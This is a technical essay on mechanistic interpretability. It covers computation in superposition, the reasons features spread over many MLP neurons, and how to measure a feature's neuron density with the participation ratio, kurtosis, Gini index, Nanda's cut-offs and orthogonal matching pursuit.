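One reason a network might share neurons despite these drawbacks is that it can then compute more functions than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction for the task that Newgas later used, in which a layer has to make available the "and" of every pair of its inputs.

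Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs that are either on or off, with three on at a time, and we want to detect when both inputs in any given pair are on. Giving each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), would take 499,500 neurons. If we have only 10,000, we can set each input weight to 1 with probability 1/10 and to 0 otherwise, and give every neuron a bias of −1. Each neuron then receives a random set of about 100 inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. Any two inputs are both connected to about 100 neurons, and the readout for that pair is the average activation of those neurons.

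There are three cases to check:

- If both inputs of the pair are on, each of the 100 neurons receives 2 − 1 = 1. About ten of them also read the third active input and output 2, so the average is about 1.1.
- If only one input of the pair is on, it just cancels the bias, and each neuron's output is the number of other active inputs it reads. There are two of these, so the average is about 0.2.
- If neither input of the pair is on, a neuron needs at least two of the three active inputs to fire. The average is about 0.03.

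Because the connections are random, the 0.2 in the second case varies by about 0.04 from one combination of inputs to another. A threshold of 0.5 therefore separates the first case from the others very well. Each neuron in this layer contributes to nearly 5,000 pairs, so its strongest inputs would look like a random assortment. Removing one neuron would change any one of those averages by about a hundredth.

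Hänni and colleagues require the readout to be within some error ε of 0 or 1 on every input, which is stricter than requiring a threshold that works and lets later layers compute with the result. They connect inputs to neurons with probability (log m)²/√d, for m inputs and d neurons, and prove that about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons are enough. This number grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but with ε = 0.1, natural logarithms and the unstated constant set to 1, it exceeds the number of pairs until m reaches about 400,000. The construction can work at smaller sizes, as the example with 1,000 inputs shows, but the proof does not cover them.

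The inputs can themselves be in superposition, in which case the layer needs about √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Small errors would accumulate over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that shrink them. A network of width d can then imitate a Boolean circuit about d^1.5 wide. In experiments on GPT-2 small, slightly changing an activation vector hardly affected the output, which Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence of such error correction in a real model.

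Computing with features still takes many more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) established the first lower bounds on the size of networks that compute in superposition. According to a comparison Newgas quotes from the paper, on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons can compute m′ pairwise "ands", whereas a layer that only has to represent m′ features may need as few as log m′.

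The random construction reads each pair from about 100 of the example's 10,000 neurons. Hänni and colleagues also describe a version that uses every neuron, with input weights drawn from a normal distribution and biases set to zero. To read out a pair, they add the activations of the neurons on which the pair's two weights have the same sign and subtract the activations of those on which the signs differ. When both inputs are on, two weights of the same sign change a neuron's input more than two that partly cancel, and the ReLU turns the larger change into a higher average activation. The difference between the two groups is therefore positive when both inputs are on and averages zero otherwise, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d.

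Newgas's trained networks use the same rule of adding matches and subtracting mismatches. When he froze the input weights at random values and trained only the readout, he got a similar pattern of output weights. Training the input weights as well improved the loss by only a constant factor. The dense solution is therefore easy to find in training, because a randomly initialised layer already contains most of it. If you can read every pairwise "and" out of an untrained layer, then finding one in a trained network does not show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues draw this conclusion both for classifiers trained on activations and for features that SAEs find.

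Newgas also argues that the dense solution is more accurate than the sparse construction as long as s grows more slowly than √d/(log m)². That comparison holds in the limit of large networks, and we can infer little from it about his own networks. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula gives a connection probability of 0.67, so the "sparse" construction would not be sparse.

### Other reasons to spread a feature

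If nothing favours the neuron axes, features will spread over many neurons by default. Elhage and colleagues point out in their work on the residual stream that a feature with an arbitrary direction in d dimensions contributes about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate. In a layer of 10,240 neurons, that is about 0.01. Such a feature need not be in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that one can rotate a set of orthogonal features so that every neuron responds to several of them, even though the features do not interfere.

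Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights during training, can also favour spreading. If a readout needs a total strength of 1, a single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while n weights of 1/n give n × 1/n² = 1/n. Newgas gives this as a further reason why training tends to produce dense circuits. The reduction depends on the neurons' input weights being there already, as they are in his networks, where all the outputs share them. If a feature instead needs n neurons of its own, each with an input weight and an output weight of 1/√n, they still pass the feature on with a total strength of 1, but the penalty is n × 2/n = 2 for any n, so spreading doesn't reduce it.

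Spreading a feature over many neurons protects it against the failure of individual ones. Dropout, a training method that sets a random share of activations to zero, routinely causes such failures. If it removes 10 per cent of activations and scales up the rest to compensate, a feature on one neuron disappears on one input in ten. The same feature fluctuates by about 11 per cent when spread over ten neurons, and by about 1 per cent over a thousand. Spreading helps only against noise that arises separately in each neuron. An error already present in the residual stream affects all the neurons together, so it does not average out.

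Dense codes can also represent a very large number of things. Olah takes an extreme example from Thorpe (1989), in which four neurons, each on or off, represent every combination of colour and shape with a different pattern. This gives 16 patterns, whereas a code with one neuron per object would need 16 neurons to represent as many objects. However, the code cannot represent two objects at once, and most general properties are hard to read from it. Suppose two red objects have the patterns 00 and 11 on the first two neurons, and two blue objects have 01 and 10. No threshold on a weighted sum of these two neurons separates the red objects from the blue ones.

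Between this extreme and one neuron per feature, sparsity determines how much features can share neurons. Olah argues that when features rarely occur together, most combinations of activations go unused, and the network can assign them to more features. If at most a fixed number of features are active at once, the number that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If many features are often active together, the network can fit only one per neuron.

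### What favours a few neurons

A neuron can filter out noise only if the feature moves it by much more than the noise does. If unrelated variation in the input has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 3 above the usual input, noise alone activates the neuron on about 0.13 per cent of inputs. A feature that adds 6 to the input will activate it almost every time, so the output contains little noise. No threshold can do this for a feature that adds 0.1. Each neuron then has to pass the noise on with the signal, and the noise can be removed only when a later layer adds up the whole population. When the layer has to compute something nonlinear, the fourth-power penalty adds to the advantage of moving a few neurons strongly.

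Keeping codes small also limits the overlap between them, which matters when all the weights are positive. In the 50-neuron network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reverse-engineered, two random five-neuron codes would share half a neuron on average, or a tenth of each code. Two random 25-neuron codes would share half their neurons on average, and an active feature would leak strongly into the outputs of the others. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained codes with designed ones, the best design used exactly five neurons per feature, put every neuron in the same number of codes, and kept the overlap between codes as small as possible. Its loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network, compared with 1.67 times for equally regular codes whose overlap they had not reduced. Newgas's dense networks avoid the leakage by using negative output weights, which cancel most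 of the overlap.

Sharing also appeared in this network when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the fourth power of the error in the loss with powers of 2.5, 3, 6 or 8. Each time, the network spread its errors evenly over all 100 features. Only the ordinary squared error, which penalizes large errors less heavily, produced a solution without sharing.

Giving a feature its own neurons also helps more when the feature is common than when it is rare. If two overlapping features are each present on half of all inputs, independently of each other, then each interferes with the other on half of the inputs that contain it. If each is present on one input in a thousand, that fraction falls to one in a thousand. Dedicated neurons also help more when a feature is important, meaning that the loss counts errors on it heavily, because interference then raises the loss more. When the networks in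 *Toy Models of Superposition* had a ReLU on the hidden layer, common features each had a single neuron, and features shared neurons more as they became rarer.

### The optimiser

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may also bias features toward the axes. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

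This makes the result depend on the coordinate system. Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1. Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78), and Adam's step is again proportional to (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which moves only the first weight. Gradient descent would take the same step in either coordinate system.

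Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam after experiments with rotations. They used a 200-million-parameter language model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes reached extreme values. They then trained new versions with a fixed random rotation wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and these performed as well as the original.

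When every layer used the same rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared in the rotated coordinates where the layers compute. When each layer had its own rotation, they almost vanished there too. So the model does not need extreme values on particular axes to work well, and these values depend mostly on many layers using the same axes.

*S2D* (2026), a paper on making activations easier to compress, reviews later evidence that supports the same conclusion. Models trained with Adam develop activations with very high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, while models trained with plain gradient descent have much lower kurtosis throughout training. Making Adam's step sizes more uniform across weights also reduces the outliers.

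Other optimisers differ in whether they depend on the axes. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied models that use two weight matrices only through their product. Rotating both matrices together leaves the product unchanged, so the rotated and unrotated versions start out as the same function. Gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo keep the two versions computing the same function throughout training. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor, which apply a nonlinear operation to each coordinate separately, do not. Renumbering the coordinates or flipping their signs, however, does not affect Adam's result. In a transformer's attention layers, two equivalent copies trained with Adam diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their combined query-key matrices differed by 56 per cent.

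Singh also tested the cause directly, on the task of recovering a simple matrix from incomplete measurements. Gradually replacing Adam's separate step sizes with one common step size lowered the error from 0.570 to 0.201. The separate step sizes therefore cause much of the difference in which solution the optimiser finds.

This is only indirect evidence about MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues measured the residual stream, and Singh's experiments cover matrix recovery, attention and small adapters for fine-tuning. Inside an MLP layer, the nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes, so Adam can at most strengthen an existing preference for them. An optimiser can also depend on the axes without aligning features with them. A direct test would train the same language model with Adam and with Muon and compare how many neurons its features use.

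### A smaller layer imitating a larger one

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied what happens to single-neuron functions when a network has too few neurons to keep them all. They took the MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons, and trained new MLPs of the same design but various widths to reproduce its output on ordinary web text. They counted an original neuron as copied if its input and output weights both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of some neuron in the new MLP.

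| Neurons in the new MLP | Original neurons copied | How well activation energy predicts copying (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 0.73 |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 0.83 |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 0.90 |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 0.94 |

A neuron's activation energy is its average squared activation, so neurons that fire often or strongly have high energy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copied neuron has higher energy than a randomly chosen uncopied one, with 0.5 meaning no relation. The narrower the new MLP, the more strictly its neurons were limited to high-energy functions. This fits the prediction that common and important features get their own neurons.

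Almost all the copies disappeared between the widest and the narrowest MLP, but the share of output variance left unexplained rose only from 2.3 to 15.2 per cent. The narrow MLPs must therefore reproduce much of the original output without copying the neurons that produced it.

To find out which functions survived without a copy, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the layer's output along each original neuron's output direction. They took the difference between the output on tokens where the neuron was among the 32 most active and the output on all other tokens, then divided it by the standard deviation. They counted the neuron's function as represented if the new MLP kept at least 70 per cent of this separation. Under a more lenient definition of a copy, 7 per cent of the original neurons met this test without a copy in the MLP with 2,560 neurons, and 9 per cent met it with one.

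There is moderate evidence that these functions survive. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried to predict the original neurons' activations from all the neurons of the new MLP. The prediction explained 86 per cent of the variance for a typical copied neuron and 62 per cent for a typical neuron represented without a copy. But it also explained 53 per cent for neurons of similar energy in neither group, so much of the explained variance may come from ordinary correlation between neurons.

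The most closely examined case is neuron 4300, the opening-bracket neuron whose effect the smaller MLP reproduces through neurons for other punctuation and for digits. Its best match in the smaller MLP has a similarity of only 0.256. The dash neuron produces a separation of 3.1 by itself, more than the whole MLP's 1.8, because other neurons reduce it. The dash neuron is a reasonable substitute for neuron 4300, since on 87 of the 100 tokens where it fires most strongly, neuron 4300 is among the 32 most active neurons in the original layer.

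One neuron is enough to create the shift, so this feature is not spread over hundreds of neurons, but it shows one way such spreading could begin. The dash neuron's output is only weakly aligned with the direction of neuron 4300, and it also pushes along the directions of several other original neurons that tend to be active on the same tokens. The dash neuron therefore contributes slightly to each of these neurons' functions, though its main role is something else. Combining several such neurons can make the imitation more accurate.

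## Measuring density from the weights

In the ten-neuron and thousand-neuron codes above, every neuron had the same weight, so counting them was easy. But an SAE trained on a layer of 2,048 neurons learns a decoder direction with 2,048 weights for each feature. Hardly any of these weights are exactly zero, so counting the nonzero ones would give about 2,048 for every feature. Counting only the weights above some threshold would make the result depend on the threshold, as Hurley and Rickard (2008) object in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, so the usual measures use the sizes of all the weights.

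### The formulas

Let v₁, …, v_N be a direction's weights on the N neurons of a layer. Each neuron's share of the squared length is

pᵢ = vᵢ² / (v₁² + … + v_N²)

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest of these. It ranges from k/N, when all weights have the same size, to 1, when at most k neurons have any weight. A top-10 share of 0.8 means that the ten largest weights alone reproduce the direction with a cosine similarity of √0.8, or about 0.89. Because k is fixed, very different directions can have the same share. A top-10 share of about one third could come from thirty equal neurons, or from one neuron with 0.3 of the squared length and a thin spread over all the others.

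The participation ratio needs no k:

PR = (Σ vᵢ²)² / Σ vᵢ⁴ = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The participation ratio equals k when k neurons have equal weights and the rest have zero, and it ranges from 1 to N. Large weights dominate because the ratio squares each neuron's share of the squared length. If one neuron has half the squared length, the ratio stays below 4 no matter how many neurons share the other half.

Kurtosis measures how heavy-tailed the weights are. With m as their mean, it is

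K = (1/N) Σ (vᵢ − m)⁴ / [(1/N) Σ (vᵢ − m)²]²

Normally distributed weights give 3, and many papers subtract this to report excess kurtosis. If the weights average zero, one of the two factors of 1/N in the denominator cancels the one in the numerator, leaving

K = N Σ vᵢ⁴ / (Σ vᵢ²)² = N / PR

So within one layer, kurtosis and participation ratio contain the same information. They differ across layers of different sizes because kurtosis grows with N. Ten equal neurons have a kurtosis of about 205 in a layer of 2,048 and 1,024 in a layer of 10,240, while the participation ratio is 10 in both. The identity is only approximate when the mean is not zero. If all ten weights are positive, the exact kurtosis in the smaller layer is 203.

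A gentler measure is the L1/L2 ratio, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the direction's length:

R = Σ |vᵢ| / √(Σ vᵢ²)

It lies between 1 and √N, and its square is again k for k equal weights. Hoyer's version rescales it to run the other way:

H = (√N − R) / (√N − 1)

Hoyer used this score in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* to let the user set in advance how sparse the factors of a matrix should be. The score H is 1 when a single weight is nonzero and 0 when all weights are equal (*Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, 2009). *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) still uses H because it does not depend on the direction's length, but cautions that it arguably measures skewness, not sparsity.

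The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the absolute weights from smallest to largest, |v|₍₁₎ to |v|₍N₎, and compute

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (|v|₍ₖ₎ / Σ |vᵢ|) × (N − k + ½) / N

The Gini index is based on a curve showing the share of total weight held by the 10 per cent of neurons with the smallest weights, the smallest 20 per cent, and so on. Equal weights give a straight diagonal line. The index is twice the area between the curve and that line, so it runs from 0 to 1 − 1/N for N neurons.

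### Four directions on 2,048 neurons

The measures can disagree sharply. The first direction below has ten equal weights and zeros elsewhere. The second has normally distributed weights. The third has half its squared length on ten equally weighted neurons and normally distributed weights on the remaining 2,038. The fourth is built the same way but has only a fifth of its squared length on the ten. The column "neurons for half" gives the smallest number of neurons that together hold half of the squared length.

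| Direction | Top-10 share | Neurons for half | PR | Kurtosis | R² | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal weights | 100% | 5 | 10 | 205 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Normal | 5% | 254 | 683 | 3 | 1,304 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Half on ten neurons | 50% | 10 | 39 | 52 | 768 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| A fifth on ten neurons | 20% | 169 | 202 | 10 | 1,131 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

In the third direction, each of the ten neurons has a share of 0.05, so they contribute 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 to Σpᵢ². The other 2,038 neurons split the remaining 0.5. For normal weights the average fourth power is three times the squared variance, so these neurons contribute 3 × 0.5² / 2,038 ≈ 0.0004. The participation ratio is therefore 1 / 0.0254, or about 39.4, and the kurtosis is 2,048 / 39.4, or about 52.

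This direction has ten large weights and a long tail of small ones. The participation ratio combines both into one number, so its value of 39 doesn't correspond to a distinct group of 39 neurons. A plot of the top-k share against k would show the two parts separately, rising steeply up to k = 10 and slowly after that.

The fourth direction counts as dense by its top-10 share, since four fifths of its squared length lies outside the ten neurons. But its weights are far from normally distributed. Their kurtosis is 10, while the kurtosis of 2,048 normal draws varies by only about 0.11 from sample to sample. Each of the ten weights is about seven times the typical size of the others.

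The top-10 share and the kurtosis measure different things. A high top-10 share means that a short list of neurons describes most of the direction. A kurtosis well above 3 means only that the neuron axes are special for this direction. The baseline is 3 because rotating the direction at random would make its weights approximately normal. The kurtosis can easily exceed this baseline. One neuron with 5 per cent of the squared length, in an otherwise normal direction, raises it to 7.8. Weights from a Laplace distribution, which has smoothly heavier tails than the normal, have a kurtosis of 6 without any distinct group of large weights.

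Kurtosis also depends on the choice of axes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) projects a neuron's weight vector onto the model's vocabulary, so that each coordinate is a token, and computes kurtosis there. Among neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts, the median neuron had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B. In the neuron basis, all these neurons are equally dense, because each is a single neuron with a participation ratio of 1. Any direction has the maximum kurtosis in a coordinate system with an axis along it.

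### What a good measure should do

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria, which they phrase in terms of wealth:

- Taking from a richer coefficient and giving to a poorer one lowers sparsity.
- Multiplying all coefficients by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Adding the same amount to every coefficient lowers sparsity.
- Duplicating the whole list changes nothing.
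- Making one coefficient richer and richer eventually raises sparsity.
- Adding zeros raises sparsity.

Only the Gini index passes all six tests. Hoyer's measure fails just the duplication test, which hardly matters when all directions come from the same layer. Hurley and Rickard also include 1/PR, which they call κ₄, and it fails three tests.

Two of those failures are desirable when counting neurons. If a feature uses ten neurons, the count should stay at ten when unused neurons are added to the layer and double when the list is duplicated, and the participation ratio behaves this way.

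The participation ratio's third failure is that it can fall when weight moves from a larger neuron to a smaller one, even though the direction should then look more spread out. For example, when the weights (0.3, 1, 2) become (0.31, 0.99, 2), the ratio falls from 1.523 to 1.518. This happens because the transfer reduces the total squared length, which raises the third neuron's share of it. If squared length is transferred instead of weight, the ratio always rises, as it should.

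Hurley and Rickard are also concerned that κ₄ barely changes until a vector is already very sparse. For k equal weights, κ₄ is 1/k, so halving k from 2,048 to 1,024 raises it by 0.0005, while halving k from 2 to 1 raises it by 0.5. Using the participation ratio or its logarithm avoids this problem.

Despite its perfect score, the Gini index is poorly suited to finding neuron-sparse features. It is 0.45 for the direction with half its squared length on ten neurons and 0.41 for the direction with normally distributed weights. The values are close because the index uses absolute weights, and those ten neurons have only 8 per cent of the summed absolute weight. The L1/L2 ratio has the same problem. Computing the Gini index on squared weights widens the gap, to 0.81 and 0.64, but the top-10 share separates the two directions far more clearly, at 50 and 5 per cent.

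### Nanda's cut-offs

Nanda sorted the features of his SAE by two numbers, the share of the largest neuron and the combined share of the next nine. He left out features that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000. The procedure for the rest is as follows:

1. Square the feature's decoder weights and divide by their sum.
2. Add up the ten largest shares. If the total is below 0.35, the feature is dense.
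3. If not, look at the largest share and the next nine separately. If the largest is above 0.35 and the next nine add up to less than 0.1, the feature is on one neuron.
4. Everything else counts as about ten neurons.

He called this a crude metric and chose the cut-offs from a scatter plot in which he saw two or three rough clusters. They give the expected labels for the first two directions in the table, "about ten" and "dense". The third also counts as about ten and the fourth as dense. Near the boundaries, though, the labels can mislead:

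| Direction | Largest share | Next nine | PR | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 equal neurons | 0.04 | 0.32 | 28 | About ten |
| 29 equal neurons | 0.03 | 0.31 | 29 | Dense |
| 0.89 on one neuron, the rest on nine others | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.3 | About ten |
| 0.30 on one neuron, the rest normal | 0.30 | 0.03 | 11 | Dense |

A direction with 29 equal neurons falls into the same class as a normal one, though 29 neurons are few enough to inspect one by one. The direction in the third row is almost a single neuron, but the small remainder on the next nine just exceeds 0.1. A study that uses the cut-offs should therefore also report the distribution of the two shares, so readers can see how many features lie close to a boundary.

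### Encoder or decoder weights

Nanda used decoder weights because he expected them to be closer than the encoder weights to the direction the model uses to represent the feature. The encoder also corrects for interference, so a feature's encoder and decoder weights can point in quite different directions. In his SAE, their median cosine similarity was 0.5.

A gap of that size can change whether a feature is labeled dense. Suppose a feature's decoder lies entirely on one neuron, and its encoder has a cosine of 0.5 with the decoder. That neuron then accounts for 0.25 of the encoder's squared length. If the encoder's weights on the other 2,047 neurons are normally distributed, the nine largest add about 0.03. The encoder's top-10 share is therefore about 0.28, so it counts as dense, while the decoder counts as a single-neuron feature.

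Both labels would be correct. Decoder weights are the natural choice for finding which neurons represent a feature, and encoder weights for finding which neurons an observer would have to read.

### Units

A weight of 1 means something different on a neuron that usually stays below 0.1 than on one that regularly reaches 50. Such differences in scale are common in real layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the average squared activation of neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B spans four orders of magnitude, so typical activations differ by up to a factor of 100.

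For ReLU neurons, part of the scale is arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output vector by 10 leaves the layer's function unchanged. If a feature has a weight of 1 on each of ten neurons and one neuron is rescaled this way, that neuron's weight becomes 10 and it accounts for 100/109, or 92 per cent, of the squared length. Nanda's procedure would move the feature from "about ten" to "one neuron", even though the network behaves the same. Gated neurons can be rescaled in the same way through their linear value, but rescaling plain GELU neurons would change the function.

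There are two ways to remove the arbitrary scale. One can multiply each decoder weight by the length of the neuron's output vector, which gives the size of that neuron's contribution to the layer's output. Or one can divide each decoder weight by the standard deviation of the neuron's activation, which gives how far the feature moves the neuron relative to its usual variation. (For encoder weights one would multiply by the standard deviation instead, because the encoder reads activations.)

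The two corrections can still disagree. Suppose a feature raises each of ten neurons by one standard deviation, and all ten have output vectors of the same length, but one neuron has a standard deviation of 10 while the others have 1. All ten neurons respond equally relative to their usual variation, but the neuron with the larger standard deviation contributes ten times as much to the output as each of the others, so the feature's contribution is concentrated on that neuron. Response relative to usual variation matters more for recognising the feature from activations, and contribution to the output matters more for predicting what an ablation would do.

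### What the output projection discards

Nanda's model has 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. The output projection turns the neurons' activations into those 512 numbers, so at least 2,048 − 512 = 1,536 dimensions of activation space, or 75 per cent, have no effect on its output. Changing the activations only along these dimensions raises some and lowers others, but their contributions cancel and the rest of the model receives the same input.

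The proportions are similar in current models. Based on the sizes Shabalin and Piotrowski list, the output projection discards at least 75 per cent of the dimensions in Gemma 3 4B, 71 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 67 per cent in Qwen 3 8B.

A random direction in Nanda's layer would have 75 per cent of its squared length in the ignored part, give or take 1.3 percentage points. The directions his SAE learned varied much more, but most of them also had a large share of their squared length there. An SAE trained on activations has to reconstruct this part too, because its training objective doesn't account for whether the model uses it.

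It might seem sensible to remove the ignored part before measuring density. If W is the output projection, a matrix with 512 rows and 2,048 columns, the part of a direction v that the model can use is

Pv, where P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

But this projection makes even a single neuron look dense. Let v be 1 on neuron i and 0 elsewhere. After the projection, neuron i's share of the squared length is Pᵢᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of P. The diagonal entries add up to 512, the number of dimensions that P keeps, so they average 512/2,048 = 0.25 across the layer. The other 0.75 of the squared length lies on other neurons. If it is spread roughly like normally distributed weights, the top-10 share is about 0.28, and an individual neuron would count as dense under Nanda's cut-offs.

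Projection therefore gives the wrong list of neurons for the causal question. Of all the activation patterns that have the same effect on the output, Pv has the smallest norm, and patterns with small norms tend to be spread over many neurons. The original pattern has a larger norm but is simpler, with only one active neuron. To find out whether a few neurons can produce a feature's effect, we have to search directly for a small set that does. Features from dictionaries trained on the residual stream require the same search.

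### Noise makes directions look denser

A learned direction is an estimate, and small errors in many weights add up. Suppose the true feature lies on one neuron with a weight of 1, and the SAE's estimate has an independent error of about 0.022 in each of the 2,048 weights. The squared errors sum to 2,048 × 0.022² ≈ 1, about the same as the feature's own squared weight. The neuron's share of the total squared weight therefore drops from 1 to about 0.5.

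For a feature on ten equal neurons, errors must reach about 14 per cent of the size of its weights to reduce the ten neurons' combined share to a fifth, compared with 4.4 per cent for a feature on one neuron. The result would look much like the fourth direction in the table. The participation ratio would rise from 10 to about 202, and the feature would count as dense under Nanda's cut-offs. Noise of this kind rarely makes a dense feature look sparse, because random errors are very unlikely to cancel hundreds of small weights. So a low density measured on a noisy direction is fairly trustworthy, but a high one may overstate the true density.

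High kurtosis can be a sign of the problem, but it cannot distinguish noise around a ten-neuron feature from ten strong neurons within a truly dense one. A better test is to train a second dictionary with a different random seed. If both runs estimate the same direction with independent errors, the cosine similarity between their estimates is roughly the share of squared length that is not noise. For the noisy ten-neuron feature, this would be only about 0.2, so the two copies would be hard to match. If they can be matched, the ten largest neurons can be chosen from the first run and their share of squared length measured in the second, so that the errors that affected the choice do not inflate the share.

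Random starting weights are one known source of such errors. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the initial weights of transcoders that keep only the 64 strongest features on each token, and compared them with the final ones. Among features that do not match a single neuron, the median cosine similarity between the trained encoder and its random starting point was 0.48. This means that about 23 per cent of the typical encoder's squared length still lay along its random starting vector, which is dense by construction. The encoders of features that match a neuron kept almost none of their starting direction. In a transcoder with a different activation rule, JumpReLU, most features that fire at all had moved far from their starting points, so the size of this error depends on the training method.

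### Directions in the residual stream

The decoder directions of transcoders, and of SAEs trained on an MLP's output, are residual-stream vectors with no neuron weights to read off. One can try to express such a direction d as a sum of the neurons' output vectors,

d = v₁o₁ + v₂o₂ + … + v_N o_N

but when neurons outnumber dimensions, infinitely many choices of the weights work. In Nanda's model there are 512 equations for 2,048 unknowns.

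A case with three neurons and two dimensions already shows what this does to a measure of density. Let the output vectors be o₁ = (1, 0), o₂ = (0, 1) and o₃ = (0.71, 0.71), and let the direction be d = (0.71, 0.71). Three exact solutions are:

| Weights on the three neurons | Neurons used | PR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71, 0.71, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.50 | 3 | 2.7 |

The last solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, and standard least-squares software returns this kind of solution when a problem has many. It corresponds to Pv above and is the densest of the three. Its participation ratio would depend as much on the solver as on the feature.

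A better-defined question is how well the best set of k neurons can reproduce d. Answering it exactly is impractical because a layer of 10,240 neurons has about 460 trillion possible sets of four. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient exact method is known, and describes the standard approximation in its appendix.

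### Orthogonal matching pursuit

That approximation is orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds the list one neuron at a time. It first rescales all output vectors to length 1. The residual is the part of d not yet explained, so at the start it is d itself.

1. Compute the dot product of every neuron's output vector with the residual, and add the neuron with the largest absolute value to the list.
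2. Refit the weights of all neurons on the list together by least squares. If A is the matrix whose columns are their output vectors, the new weights are (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀd.
3. Subtract the fitted sum from d to get the new residual.
4. Repeat until the list has k neurons or the residual is small enough.

Refitting in step 2 matters because output vectors overlap. Plain matching pursuit skips the refit and sets each new neuron's weight from the current residual alone. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that the residual is then guaranteed to be at right angles only to the output vector of the neuron picked last, whereas the orthogonal version keeps it at right angles to the output vector of every neuron on the list. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates results showing that plain matching pursuit still improves at each step and eventually reaches the best fit the vectors allow.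 However, it may return to neurons it has already used.

Both versions are greedy, and an early choice can be wrong. Suppose d = (1, 1, 0) and three neurons have the output vectors

o₁ = (1, 0, 0), o₂ = (0, 1, 0), o₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53)

Neurons 1 and 2 together give d exactly. But the dot products of neurons 1, 2 and 3 with d are 1, 1 and 1.2, so the method starts with neuron 3. It then adds neuron 1 (tied with neuron 2) and refits, which gives weights of 0.94 on neuron 3 and 0.44 on neuron 1. The cosine similarity with d is 0.88. At the third step it adds neuron 2, and the refit gives weights of 1, 1 and 0 on neurons 1, 2 and 3. This matches d exactly, but the method has selected three neurons when two are enough, and stopping at two would have given the wrong pair.

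Even an exact fit may not be unique. In a worked example in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), orthogonal matching pursuit reproduces a target exactly from the first and third of three vectors, with weights of 1.19 and 1.88. The first and second vectors also reproduce it exactly, with weights of 1 and 2, and their absolute weights have a smaller sum. Both solutions use two neurons, so the density estimate is the same, but the lists of neurons differ.

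Normalisation layers can also distort the comparison. Gemma 3 rescales each coordinate of the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the Gemma Scope transcoders predict the rescaled output. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore divide each transcoder decoder by the scaling factors before comparing it with the neurons' output vectors.

### How good a fit is good?

With thousands of neurons to choose from, some will point roughly along any direction by chance. A fit therefore needs a baseline, which one obtains by running the same method on random directions. If the output vectors themselves point in random directions, one can estimate the result without an experiment. The squared cosine between a random direction and one neuron averages 1/m in m dimensions, and orthogonal matching pursuit picks the largest of N such values, then the next, and so on. This gives approximately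 the following cosine similarities:

| Model | Neurons | Dimensions | One neuron | Four neurons | Ten neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's model | 2,048 | 512 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 1,152 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

A cosine of 0.4 from ten neurons would be remarkable in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Nanda's small model. In Gemma 3 4B, the four-neuron fits to the two "red" features have cosines of 0.85 and 0.78, which are far above chance.

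The baseline also applies to each neuron added to a fit. In Gemma 3 4B, the fourth neuron added to the fit of a random direction explains about 0.5 per cent of the direction's squared length. In the fit to "red" feature 28197, the fourth neuron is 4137, which fires on "R" and has a weight of 0.09. If its output vector has length 1 and overlaps little with the others, it explains about 0.8 per cent, not much more than the 0.5 per cent expected by chance. Its meaning fits the feature, which is some evidence for including it, but its weight alone is not enough.

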